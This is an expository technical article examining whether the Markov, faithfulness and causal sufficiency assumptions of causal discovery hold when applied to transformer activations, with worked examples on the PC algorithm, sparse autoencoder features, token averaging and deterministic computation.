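# Do the assumptions of causal discovery hold inside a transformer?

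## What causal discovery assumes and what a transformer computes

Causal discovery infers causes from recorded data, usually without an experiment. Its methods look for patterns of statistical independence among several measured variables and use them to construct a graph of which variables could have caused which. Scientists use it where experiments are too expensive or impossible. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes a case from plant biology, where the aim was to find genes that influence when thale cress flowers. The data were the activity levels of 21,326 genes in only 47 samples. Of the 25 genes that the search ranked highest, biologists already knew that five were causes. They could grow and test mutants for nine of the others, and four of those nine also affected flowering time.

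A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, updates them layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on a few thousand prompts and save the activations as a table, with one row per prompt and one column per internal quantity. The table looks much like the gene data, and some researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, have begun to analyse it in a similar way. But causal discovery's guarantees depend on three assumptions: the Markov condition, the faithfulness condition and causal sufficiency. Scientists usually make these assumptions about genes, patients or incomes. A transformer differs from these because it computes every internal value by a fixed formula,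 and it is not obvious that the assumptions carry over.

### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Glymour and colleagues take X → Y to mean that, in an experiment that held every other variable in the graph fixed, forcing X to vary would change Y, but forcing Y to vary would not change X. The parents of X are the variables with arrows into X, and its descendants are the variables that can be reached from X by following arrows forward. Most methods require a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

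Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if, once the third is known, knowing one gives no further information about the other. The rule for reading independence and conditional independence off a graph is called d-separation, and three small patterns cover most of it. The examples below follow Huber's *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024).

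In a chain, X → Z → Y, education (X) builds skills (Z), which raise earnings (Y). Education and earnings are associated, but the association vanishes among people with equal skills. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, family background (Z) affects both education and earnings, so they are associated even if neither affects the other. Comparing people of the same background removes that association too. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, comparing people with the same Z can create an association. Suppose a programme sends e-mail invitations (X) and text-message invitations (Y) at random, and both encourage people to enrol in a training course (Z). The two invitations are independent across the whole population but associated among people who enrolled, since someone who enrolled without an e-mail is more likely to have had a text.

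The table gives a numerical example of the same thing, using simple linear equations. Each equation adds its own Gaussian noise term, and every noise term and every variable without a cause has variance 1.

| Pattern | Equations | Correlation of X and Y | Correlation after controlling for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | Z = X + noise; Y = Z + noise | 0.58 | 0 |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | X = Z + noise; Y = Z + noise | 0.50 | 0 |
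| Collider, X → Z ← Y | Z = X + Y + noise | 0 | −0.50 |

In larger graphs, a path between X and Y can follow arrows in either direction. A set S of variables to control for blocks a path if S contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. S d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

The chain and the fork in the table have the same pattern, a dependence that disappears given Z, so no independence test can tell them apart. The same is true of the reversed chain. Graphs that entail the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. They have the same skeleton, meaning the connections without their directions, and the same colliders wherever the two causes have no edge between them.

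### The three assumptions

The *Markov condition* states that, given its parents, each variable is independent of all its non-descendants. Equivalently, every d-separation in the graph corresponds to a conditional independence in the data, and the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(V) = \prod_{X \in V} P(X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X))$$

where Pa(X) stands for the parents of X. In words, a variable's direct causes screen it off from anything further upstream.

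The *faithfulness condition* is the converse. The data contain no conditional independence beyond those that d-separation entails. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give a system that breaks it. X affects Y, and both X and Y affect Z, according to

$$Y = \alpha X + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad Z = \beta Y - \alpha\beta X + \varepsilon_Z$$

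Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = βε_Y + ε_Z. The X terms cancel, so X and Z are independent in the data even though X affects Z along two routes.

*Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that the data include every common cause of any two measured variables. A common cause missing from the data is called a latent confounder. If an unrecorded variable L causes both Y and Z, the two will be dependent whatever else an analyst controls for, and a method that assumes sufficiency will draw an edge between them even if neither causes the other.

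Under the Markov condition, a dependence between two variables is evidence that they are connected in some way, while under the faithfulness condition, an independence is evidence that they are not directly connected. Causal sufficiency rules out a connection that runs through an unmeasured variable.

Averin and colleagues add a further requirement, that the statistical tests return the right answers, and consider it arguably the most fragile in practice. A transformer has an advantage here because anyone with the weights can generate as many samples as their computing budget allows. But the most common test, which checks for zero partial correlation, can give wrong answers at any sample size when relations are nonlinear or the noise is not Gaussian.

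### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced the PC algorithm, named for their first names, in 1991. Glymour and colleagues illustrate it on a four-variable graph with X → Z ← Y and Z → W. The algorithm receives only the data and proceeds as follows.

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge. Four variables give six edges.
2. Test each pair for plain independence. X and Y pass, so the edge X–Y goes, and the algorithm records that it needed to control for nothing to separate them.
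3. Test each remaining pair again, controlling for one neighbour of either variable. X and W are independent given Z, and so are Y and W. Both edges go, with Z on record as the separating variable. The algorithm then tries pairs of neighbours, then triples, until no edge has enough neighbours left to test. Here the skeleton X–Z, Y–Z, Z–W survives.
4. Look at each triple A–B–C whose ends do not touch. If B was not among the variables that separated A from C, then B must be a collider. Z played no part in separating X from Y, so the algorithm draws X → Z ← Y.
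5. Orient what follows by elimination. An arrow W → Z would create a second collider, X → Z ← W, which contradicts step 3. So the last edge is Z → W.

The procedure relies on the fact that, under the three assumptions, two variables share an edge if and only if conditioning on no subset of the other variables makes them independent. With independent samples and correct tests, PC converges on the true equivalence class as the data grow. In other examples some edges stay undirected, because their direction differs between graphs in the class. If faithfulness fails, as in the cancelling system above, step 2 deletes a real edge and later steps use the wrong graph.

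Glymour and colleagues say that PC can handle tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse and the relations are linear, but the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has. Users can also forbid or require particular edges based on background knowledge. In a transformer, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so the order of computation fixes the direction of any edge. Knowing this removes most of the work in steps 4 and 5 and leaves the skeleton to be found.

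A related algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), does not assume causal sufficiency. It runs additional tests and can draw a two-headed edge between two variables to indicate a latent confounder. When the independences do not determine whether an edge reflects causation, confounding or both, FCI marks the undetermined end of the edge with a circle.

### What a transformer computes

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. From then on the model keeps a running sum at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Each layer adds to it twice. In notation adapted from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues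 (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with x for the residual stream at position i after layer l,

$$\tilde{x}_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = \tilde{x}_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\tilde{x}_i^{l})$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. Each head looks at the current position and all earlier ones, gives every position j a weight, and adds up what it reads there:

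$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here each x is the residual stream after the previous layer, the matrices W are fixed after training, and d_h is the size of the head. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head attends to, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

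The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons. Both these equations and the compact version in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) leave out layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each block processes it.

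Every block only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream at each position equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP at that position. A final matrix converts this sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Heads, MLP outputs and neurons are all candidates for the variables of a causal graph, but their meanings are often obscure. Elhage and colleagues give a reason. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream. Many signals have to share the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to pull them apart. It takes an activation vector h and computes

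$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where σ is a nonlinear function, z is much longer than h, and training pushes most entries of z to zero while keeping the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The entries of z are the SAE features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, found one in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, that responds to words ending in "-self" and another that responds to hunger and thirst. The reconstruction is never perfect, and whatever it misses belongs to no feature.

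### A forward pass as a structural causal model

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forward pass, a single run of the model from prompt to output, fits the standard definition of a structural causal model, which has four parts. The exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model, are the prompt. The endogenous variables V, whose values the model determines, are the activations and the output. The functions that compute each endogenous variable from its parents are the equations above. The probability distribution over U is whatever collection of prompts a researcher draws from. The computation graph, which records what the network computes from what, is also the causal graph. It has no arrows from later tokens to earlier ones, because attention heads can only read from the current and earlier tokens.

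An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and lets everything downstream recompute. Researchers routinely do this to real models through ablation, which overwrites a component's output with zero, its average, or a value from another prompt. The last of these is usually called activation patching. McGrath and colleagues describe this situation as almost the opposite of ordinary causal research. The experimenter knows the causal model with certainty, can read every variable at once and can intervene at will, but the model has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning. The causal graph here describes the network's own computation, which they distinguish from a bolder idea they do not endorse, that networks learn causal models of the world their training data describe.

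### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Interpretability researchers often use the word "faithfulness", but they rarely mean the faithfulness condition. They usually apply it to a circuit, a part of the computation graph that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define a circuit's faithfulness as the degree to which it replicates the full model's performance. "Explanatory fidelity" is a less ambiguous name for this.

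Measuring it takes an ablation. In the best-known test case, GPT-2 Small reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare how strongly the model still prefers the right name:

$$\text{fidelity} = 100 \times \frac{\text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John), circuit only}}{\text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John), full model}}$$

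If Mary leads by 4 logits in the full model and by 3 in the circuit alone, the circuit scores 75 per cent. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates its definitions with a stricter yes-or-no criterion, under which the circuit and model must agree exactly on every possible input. Current work still uses the older term "faithfulness". *MechRL* (2026), for example, reports it alongside the number of edges the circuit keeps and the number of forward passes needed to find the circuit.

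A whole network, treated as its own circuit, has perfect explanatory fidelity because nothing is left outside it to ablate. It can still violate the faithfulness condition, because its activations may contain independences that the computation graph does not entail. A high fidelity score for a circuit is therefore no evidence that an algorithm such as PC would have recovered that circuit from recorded activations.

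### Why infer a graph when the wiring is known

Anyone who has a transformer's weights knows its wiring, but inferring a graph from data can still be useful because the wiring rules out so few connections. Every block adds to the residual stream and every later block reads from it, so each component has a possible direct connection to every component in later layers. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP. A head in the last layer can read from 143 earlier components and from the original token vectors through three separate inputs (for W_Q, W_K and W_V), which gives it 432 incoming edges. The whole model has 32,491 edges by the same count.

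One could instead draw the graph with the residual stream after each layer as a node. This graph would have few edges, but each would carry the entire stream. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out that graphs with different connections can be faithful to the same computation, and that the choice among them determines which effects count as direct.

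Most of those 32,491 edges are irrelevant to any given behaviour. Conmy and colleagues studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a two-digit number above 17. Their algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 edges, about 0.2 per cent of the total, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that circuits commonly contain under 5 per cent of a model's edges. The practical aim is to find these few edges, and they can't be identified from the computation graph alone because it is the same for every behaviour.

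ACDC finds them by experiment. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the signal along one edge at a time with the signal from a different prompt. If the model's output probabilities shift by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. Testing every candidate edge separately is feasible for 32,491 edges, but SAE features have far more edges to test. In the SAEs that Yin and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small, feature indices at a single layer exceed 29,000, and 29,000 features at each of two layers allow 841 million possible edges between them.

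Yin and colleagues therefore propose to leave out the interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features once for each prompt and fits a regression to the resulting table. This saves less computation than the number of edges suggests, because researchers can already use gradients to estimate the effects of many interventions together, with a few forward and backward passes per prompt. Yin and colleagues answer that those passes through the full model are still the largest part of the computation, and that they require more of it as models get larger.

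A more basic worry is whether a graph inferred from observations can predict the effects of interventions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that practitioners select SAE features by observation and then use them to intervene, but finds that a stronger observational signal need not mean a larger effect when someone edits the feature. The three assumptions are meant to justify inferring causal effects from observations, but Yin and colleagues do not rely on them. They grant that causal sufficiency and independent noise hold only approximately in a transformer, and they present their graph as a map of the strongest dependencies without claiming that it shows exact causal effects.

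## Checking the Markov condition: which variables, and where the randomness comes from

Anyone who runs causal discovery on a transformer must first decide which internal quantities to use as variables. If the variables are all of the network's activations, the Markov condition holds automatically. Practical studies use fewer or coarser variables, so the condition can fail.

### One root for the whole prompt

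Take the full computation graph, with a node for every activation and a single root node for the entire prompt. Each activation is a fixed function of its parents. Anyone who knows the parents' values can work out the activation exactly, so nothing else in the network can tell them more about it. The Markov condition requires no more than this, and its factorization takes a simple form:

$$P(u, v_1, \dots, v_n) = P(u) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[v_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i)\right]$$

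Here u is the prompt, the v's are the activations, and each bracket equals 1 if the activation has the value that its function gives and 0 otherwise. All of the randomness is in P(u). Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a small feedforward network in the same terms, with the input as the only exogenous variable and "no extra randomness inside the network". (The argument also makes an activation independent of its own descendants given its parents. The Markov condition doesn't ask for that, and it causes trouble for the faithfulness condition.)

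This is a special case of a general result. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) state in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* that a structural causal model with an acyclic graph satisfies the Markov condition if its noise terms are jointly independent. A transformer with one root has only one random term, so independence holds trivially. With several roots, independence has to be assumed.

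### What separates one layer from the next

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a language model as a chain in which each layer's full activation is a function of the previous layer's. Controlling for the full activation after layer 5 (the residual stream at every token position) therefore makes everything in layers 1 to 4 independent of everything from layer 6 onwards.

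The residual stream at one position is not enough to satisfy the Markov condition, because attention brings in information from other positions. Suppose that half the prompts are "Mary waved and" and half are "John waved and". Suppose too that layer 1 moves nothing between positions and that a head in layer 2 copies the name to the position of "and". The stream at "and" is the same for both prompts after layer 1 but differs after layer 2. The original vector for the name predicts that difference perfectly, even after an analyst controls for the layer-1 state at "and". Controlling for the layer-1 states at all three positions removes the dependence, because the state at the name's position already contains the information that the head copies.

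Analysts often record only the last position. McGrath and colleagues, for example, measured each layer's effect there by intervention, which does not require the activations at that position to screen off earlier layers from later ones. But a search for independences in the same recordings would find connections that appear to skip layers.

The separating sets also depend on the kind of node. If the nodes are heads and MLPs, every head in layer 4 has a direct edge to every head in layer 6, so no set of other components separates a layer 4 head from a layer 6 head. Both that graph and the chain of complete states satisfy the Markov condition.

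SAE features are a harder case because the model never uses them. An SAE computes its features z from the residual stream h, but the next layer takes h itself as input. Between layers 8 and 10, the true graph has the chain h₈ → h₉ → h₁₀, with one arrow from each h to its own z and no arrows between the z's. Yin and colleagues traced the concept of "-self" through one feature in each of layers 8 to 12 of GPT-2 Small and drew these features as a path. For the Markov condition to hold on such a path, the layer-8 and layer-10 features would have to be independent given the layer-9 feature, and the architecture doesn't guarantee this. It would if the recorded features preserved the complete state at layer 9, since, as Ninad and colleagues point out, replacing a vector with an invertible function of itself changes no independence. A single feature preserves much less than that, and even a full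 set of features leaves out the reconstruction error.

### Tokens as separate roots

To find out which words matter, an analyst might split the prompt into one root node per token. A graph with no edges between these roots implies that the tokens are independent, which is false of almost any natural text.

Suppose the first token is "New" in half the prompts and "Old" in the rest, and the second is "York" or "Town". "York" follows "New" 80 per cent of the time and "Old" 20 per cent. One feature detects "New" from the first token alone, and another detects "York" from the second token alone. If the graph treats the two tokens as separate roots, no path connects the features, so the graph entails that they are independent, but their correlation in the data is 0.6. The PC algorithm would keep an edge between them, although neither affects the other.

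Yin and colleagues report something similar in a real model, GPT-2 Small. Their graph has an edge from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for "-self". They call this edge spurious and think it probably arose because the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. They did not test this explanation, for instance by rerunning the method on sentences in which the two concepts vary independently.

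One way to repair the graph is to go back to a single root for the whole prompt, which permits any dependence between tokens but no longer shows the effect of each word. Another is to draw an arrow from each token to every later one. Any joint distribution satisfies the Markov condition on such a graph, because the probability of a text always factors into the probability of each token given those before it. For text written by people, however, these arrows describe statistical prediction and are not part of the network's computation.

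The third is to generate prompts so that the roots are independent. Using artificial sentences doesn't guarantee this. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the second "John" has to repeat one of the earlier names, so the three name tokens are dependent. The generator's choices make better roots: which name comes first, which comes second, and which of the two it repeats. It can draw these independently, except that the first two choices are slightly dependent if the names must differ.

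### Averaging over tokens

Causal discovery needs a table with the same columns in every row, but prompts differ in length, so Yin and colleagues average over tokens. For their study of SAE features, they ran 8,551 sentences through GPT-2 Small, computed 32,768 features per token after each of its 12 layers, and averaged each feature over the sentence. They averaged neuron activations the same way. Averaging preserves the order of the layers, so no cycles arise, but it does not preserve the separations.

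An example from Wahl, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables*, shows why. In transformer terms, let W₁ and W₂ be the values of one feature at two token positions, and let Y and Z be the outputs of two later heads that both give the second position twice the weight of the first:

$$Y = W_1 + 2W_2 + \eta_Y, \qquad Z = W_1 + 2W_2 + \eta_Z$$

Each η term stands for another part of the prompt that only one head reads. If W₁, W₂ and the η terms are independent and have variance 1, the correlations are as follows.

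| Controlling for | Correlation of Y and Z |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 |
| The average of W₁ and W₂ | 0.33 |
| W₁ and W₂ separately | 0 |
| W₁ + 2W₂ | 0 |

Neither head affects the other, and the two positions together explain the whole association between Y and Z. The average of the positions doesn't explain all of it, because two prompts with the same average can have different values of W₂. An analyst who had only the averages would conclude that Y and Z are directly connected. The last row shows that a single number can be enough if it weights the positions as the heads do. But attention weights vary across prompts and heads, so no fixed weighting will work for all prompts and heads.

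Averages can also hide real effects. Wahl and colleagues give the example of cholesterol, whose two main types have opposite effects on heart disease. Studies of total cholesterol have therefore reached contradictory conclusions. In a language model, a head might raise an output when a feature is active on the subject of a sentence and lower it by the same amount when it is active on the object. The feature's average over the sentence could then be uncorrelated with the output.

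Ninad and colleagues treat these as two separate requirements on any summary of a vector. Every independence between the vectors must also hold between the summaries, and vice versa. Their method, Adag, scores how well a set of summaries meets such requirements and adjusts the summaries until the score is good enough. They tested it on simulated data, including data from a climate model. Using it on a transformer would require testing independence between at least some pairs of the original vectors, which averaging was meant to avoid.

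### Grouping neurons into vectors

Another option is to keep all the numbers and treat a whole vector, such as the output of an MLP, as one node. Wahl and colleagues prove that if the Markov condition holds for the individual variables, it still holds when they are grouped. This is because any path between two individual variables follows a route through the groups, and if controlling for some groups blocks the route, controlling for all of their members blocks the path.

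The faithfulness condition does not carry over in this way. Suppose W affects only neuron Y₁, only neuron Y₂ affects Z, and the two neurons are not connected. Grouping Y₁ and Y₂ into one node Y gives the graph W → Y → Z, which suggests that W affects Z. But W and Z are independent, and changing W would not change Z. Wahl and colleagues call W an apparent cause of Z. They show that such violations of faithfulness cannot occur when groups are well enough connected internally, and they cite simulations in which violations were likely in sparse graphs but unlikely in dense ones. A transformer's full wiring is dense, and nearly every neuron has both incoming and outgoing connections. But in a sparse circuit for a single behaviour, the connections that matter could easily enter a layer through some neurons and leave through others.

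The Markov condition can also hold for groups of neurons when it fails for the individual neurons. Neurons in the same MLP layer have no edges between them, but they are dependent because they read from the same residual stream. If an analyst records two MLP layers and leaves out the stream that feeds the first, the condition fails for the individual neurons. If each layer is treated as one node, the graph is a single arrow from the first layer to the second. This graph implies no independences, so the Markov condition holds whatever the data.

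Groups that span several layers can create cycles. Suppose one node contains a head from layer 2 and a head from layer 7 because they do similar jobs, and another node contains a head from layer 5. If the layer-2 head affects the layer-5 head, which affects the layer-7 head, the arrows run both ways between the two nodes. PC's usual guarantees assume a graph without cycles. Groups that stay within a layer avoid these cycles.

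The main drawback of vector nodes is that dependence between them is hard to test statistically. Even with linear relations and Gaussian noise, Ninad and colleagues found it difficult to design tests for vectors that rarely gave false alarms and still detected real dependences in small samples. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the complete state of one layer for a 20-token prompt is 15,360 numbers. Conditioning on that state separates earlier layers from later ones by construction, but the state also determines everything computed after it, so the later layers have no remaining variation to test.

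### Where the randomness comes from

Independence is a property of a probability distribution, so a causal graph of a deterministic network needs a source of randomness, which is usually the choice of prompts. If there is only one prompt, every activation is a constant and there is nothing to correlate. Data from a collection of prompts support a graph with the prompt as its root, and the dependences in that graph are averages over the collection.

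Pooling different types of prompts can also create correlations between neurons. In their experiments on neurons, Yin and colleagues pooled ordinary prompts with the "corrupted" versions that intervention-based methods use for comparison. Suppose two neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each half of such a dataset, but both average 2 units higher on the ordinary prompts. Their correlation across the pooled data is then 0.5. The graph can account for this correlation if it includes a node for the type of prompt, with arrows to both neurons.

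Generating text adds a second source of randomness, because the model draws each token from its output probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs again. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, its earlier activations provide no further information about which one will be drawn. The Markov condition therefore holds, and in this case the token's parents leave some of its variation unexplained. The appropriate graph has a separate copy of the network for each pass and an independent root for each draw. In text that the model wrote itself, arrows from earlier tokens to later ones represent real causal paths through the network.

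Under teacher forcing, researchers feed in the correct tokens regardless of what the model would have written, so none of these extra roots exist. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) avoids teacher forcing when it tests a circuit for producing two-digit answers. The model generates the first digit during the intervention and then uses it to produce the second, so an error in the first can affect the second. A graph of that process needs a separate node for each component in each pass. With only one node per component, the graph would contain a cycle, because the last layer affects the next token, which affects the first layer.

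Rounding is a third possible source of randomness. Yin and colleagues assume that the same prompt always gives identical activations, but this can fail in practice. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. McGrath and colleagues note that a causal model can represent a noisy network by adding an exogenous node for each source of noise. If the rounding errors in different components are independent, each component gets its own exogenous node and the Markov condition still holds. If changing the number of prompts processed together alters the order of additions throughout the network, the graph needs an exogenous node shared by all the components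 affected.

These errors are tiny compared with the differences between prompts, but they are the only variation left once an analyst has controlled for all of an activation's parents. A correlation test rescales variation, however small, so it would then be measuring errors produced by the hardware.

The error term in a regression adds no randomness. If a neuron computes y = x² and an analyst fits a straight line, the points will scatter around the line, but x determines every deviation exactly. Yin and colleagues therefore call the residual in their model "linearization error".

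### One network, several graphs

The same weights can give different graphs on different prompts. Suppose a neuron is active only when a prompt names a country and asks for a capital city. If every prompt in the dataset asks for a capital, the neuron varies only with whether a country is named, so the data show that as its only parent. If no prompt asks for a capital, the neuron is always off and appears to have no parents. The data can show both parents only if both features vary across the prompts. Similarly, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", a dataset that covers only the sixteenth century cannot show whether the model uses the century.

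More data of the same kind doesn't help. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a method can't recover sentiment and topic as separate variables if the two always change together in the data. They also warn that results from one set of prompts may not hold when the distribution shifts. Asiaee therefore requires researchers to state the distributions of inputs and interventions behind every score they report. A test that swaps each of an explanation's variables with probability 0.1 supports a different claim from one that uses 0.5.

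Researchers choose the nodes as well as the prompts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists several options: whole layers, MLP and attention outputs, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions that don't line up with any one neuron. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible subsets, not counting directions, and each choice of nodes has its own parents and separating sets. So a graph inferred from activations describes particular variables over a particular distribution of prompts, and changing either can add or remove edges even if the model stays the same.

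## Checking faithfulness when activations are fixed functions of the input

The faithfulness condition rules out any independence that the causal graph does not entail. A network without internal noise routinely violates this condition. Once an analyst controls for variables that determine an activation's value, the activation is constant and therefore independent of every other variable, including those it directly affects.

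### Three copies of a coin

Let X be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let A copy X and B copy A. The causal graph X → A → B entails one conditional independence, between X and B given A. The data contain three, because conditioning on any one variable makes the other two constant, so each pair is independent given the third.

The PC algorithm starts with all three edges and keeps them after the first round of tests, because every pair is dependent when nothing is controlled for. If it next tests X and A controlling for B, it deletes that edge. It then tests A and B controlling for X, and deletes that edge too. X and B now have no other neighbours to control for, so their edge stays. The last pair tested always keeps its edge, and in this order that is the only pair with no actual direct connection. An order-independent version, often called PC-stable, fixes each variable's list of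 neighbours at the start of a round. It therefore runs all three tests and deletes every edge, leaving three perfectly correlated variables with no edges between them.

Now let A and B each flip the value they copy with probability 0.1.

| What is known | Chance that B = 1 |
|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.90 |
| A = 1 and X = 1 | 0.90 |
| A = 1 and X = 0 | 0.90 |
| X = 1 | 0.82 |
| X = 1 and A = 1 | 0.90 |
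| X = 1 and A = 0 | 0.10 |

A and B are strongly dependent given X, and because the chain is symmetric, X and A are likewise dependent given B. The only independence left is the correct one, between X and B given A, and both versions of PC find the skeleton X–A–B.

PC can fail even when only part of the chain is deterministic. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) gives an example where, in the coin example's letters, X determines A, and A has a noisy effect on B. PC deletes A–B because X fixes A, and it deletes X–B because A screens X off from B. B ends up with no connections, regardless of the order of testing.

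*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways, taken from earlier work by Glymour, that determinism can produce an independence that d-separation does not imply. The controlled variables can determine one of the two variables under test, as here, or they can determine some other set that would separate the two. The second case arises, for example, when A is a copy of X and has two noisy effects. The effects are d-separated given A but not given X, yet controlling for X also makes them independent because X determines A.

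The usual argument for assuming faithfulness is that violations require a coincidence. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) cites a proof that in linear-Gaussian and discrete systems the parameters that cause violations have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would almost never cause one. This is some reassurance about pathways that happen to cancel, but not about violations caused by determinism, because a transformer's activations have no noise of their own whatever values its weights take.

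### Why no other graph fits

One might hope to find a different graph that matches the data exactly. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, prove that in general there is none. They take a vector **X**, its mean Y, and a noisy effect of the mean, Z:

$$\mathbf{X} = (X_1, \dots, X_n), \qquad Y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i, \qquad Z = Y + N$$

where the noise N is independent of **X**. In a transformer, **X** could be a group of neurons and Z a later quantity that depends on their average and on something else. Three facts follow.

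1. **X** and Z are independent given Y, because **X** affects Z only through its mean.
2. Y and Z are independent given **X**, because **X** fixes Y.
3. Z is not independent of **X** and Y together, because Z is partly made of Y.

The proof uses the intersection axiom, which d-separation obeys in every graph. If a graph separates Z from **X** given Y, and Z from Y given **X**, then it separates Z from both **X** and Y unconditionally.

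To see why, suppose a graph has an open path from Z to **X** or Y when the analyst controls for nothing. If the path reaches Y first, the stretch from Z to Y does not pass through **X**, so controlling for **X** cannot block it, and the graph fails to entail fact 2. If it reaches **X** first, controlling for Y cannot block the stretch from Z to **X**, and the graph fails to entail fact 1. A graph that entails both facts therefore has no such path, so it also entails that Z is independent of **X** and Y together, which contradicts fact 3. Adding more nodes does not help, because the argument does not depend on which other nodes the graph contains.

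Some probability distributions violate the intersection axiom. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1988) states the axiom for distributions that give every combination of values a positive probability. The coins that sometimes flip meet this requirement because all eight combinations of X, A and B can occur, but the exact copies fail it because they produce only 000 and 111.

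### D-separation with a capital D

A modified rule, D-separation, accounts for many of the extra independences. Under this rule, a set of variables blocks a path if it does so under ordinary d-separation or if it determines some node on the path. Verma and Pearl call this rule ID-separation. In the chain of copied coins, X determines A, so controlling for X blocks the path from A to B, and the graph now entails that A and B are independent given X, which ordinary d-separation misses.

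D-separation, as Verma and Pearl define it, covers Garrabrant and colleagues' example of the vector and its mean, although they write that it does not. **X** determines Y, and Y is itself a node on the path from Y to Z, so controlling for **X** blocks the path. Their criticism would be right only if the ends of a path did not count as nodes on it.

D-separation misses cases where an effect determines its cause. The arrows in X → A → B record that X fixes A and that A fixes B. Because B is a copy of A, B also fixes A, but no arrow records this. X and A are therefore independent given B, but D-separation does not entail it. An analyst could add the fact by hand, but would have to know which of the network's functions are reversible. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, also note that earlier work left open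 whether D-separation captures every independence in a distribution.

Even a complete rule would only let us predict independences from a known graph. Inferring the graph from data is harder, because determinism lets different graphs produce the same data. The table would be the same if B copied X directly instead of copying A.

### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the graph with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors. The set of possible outcomes is a Cartesian product, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, and every variable is a function of the factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

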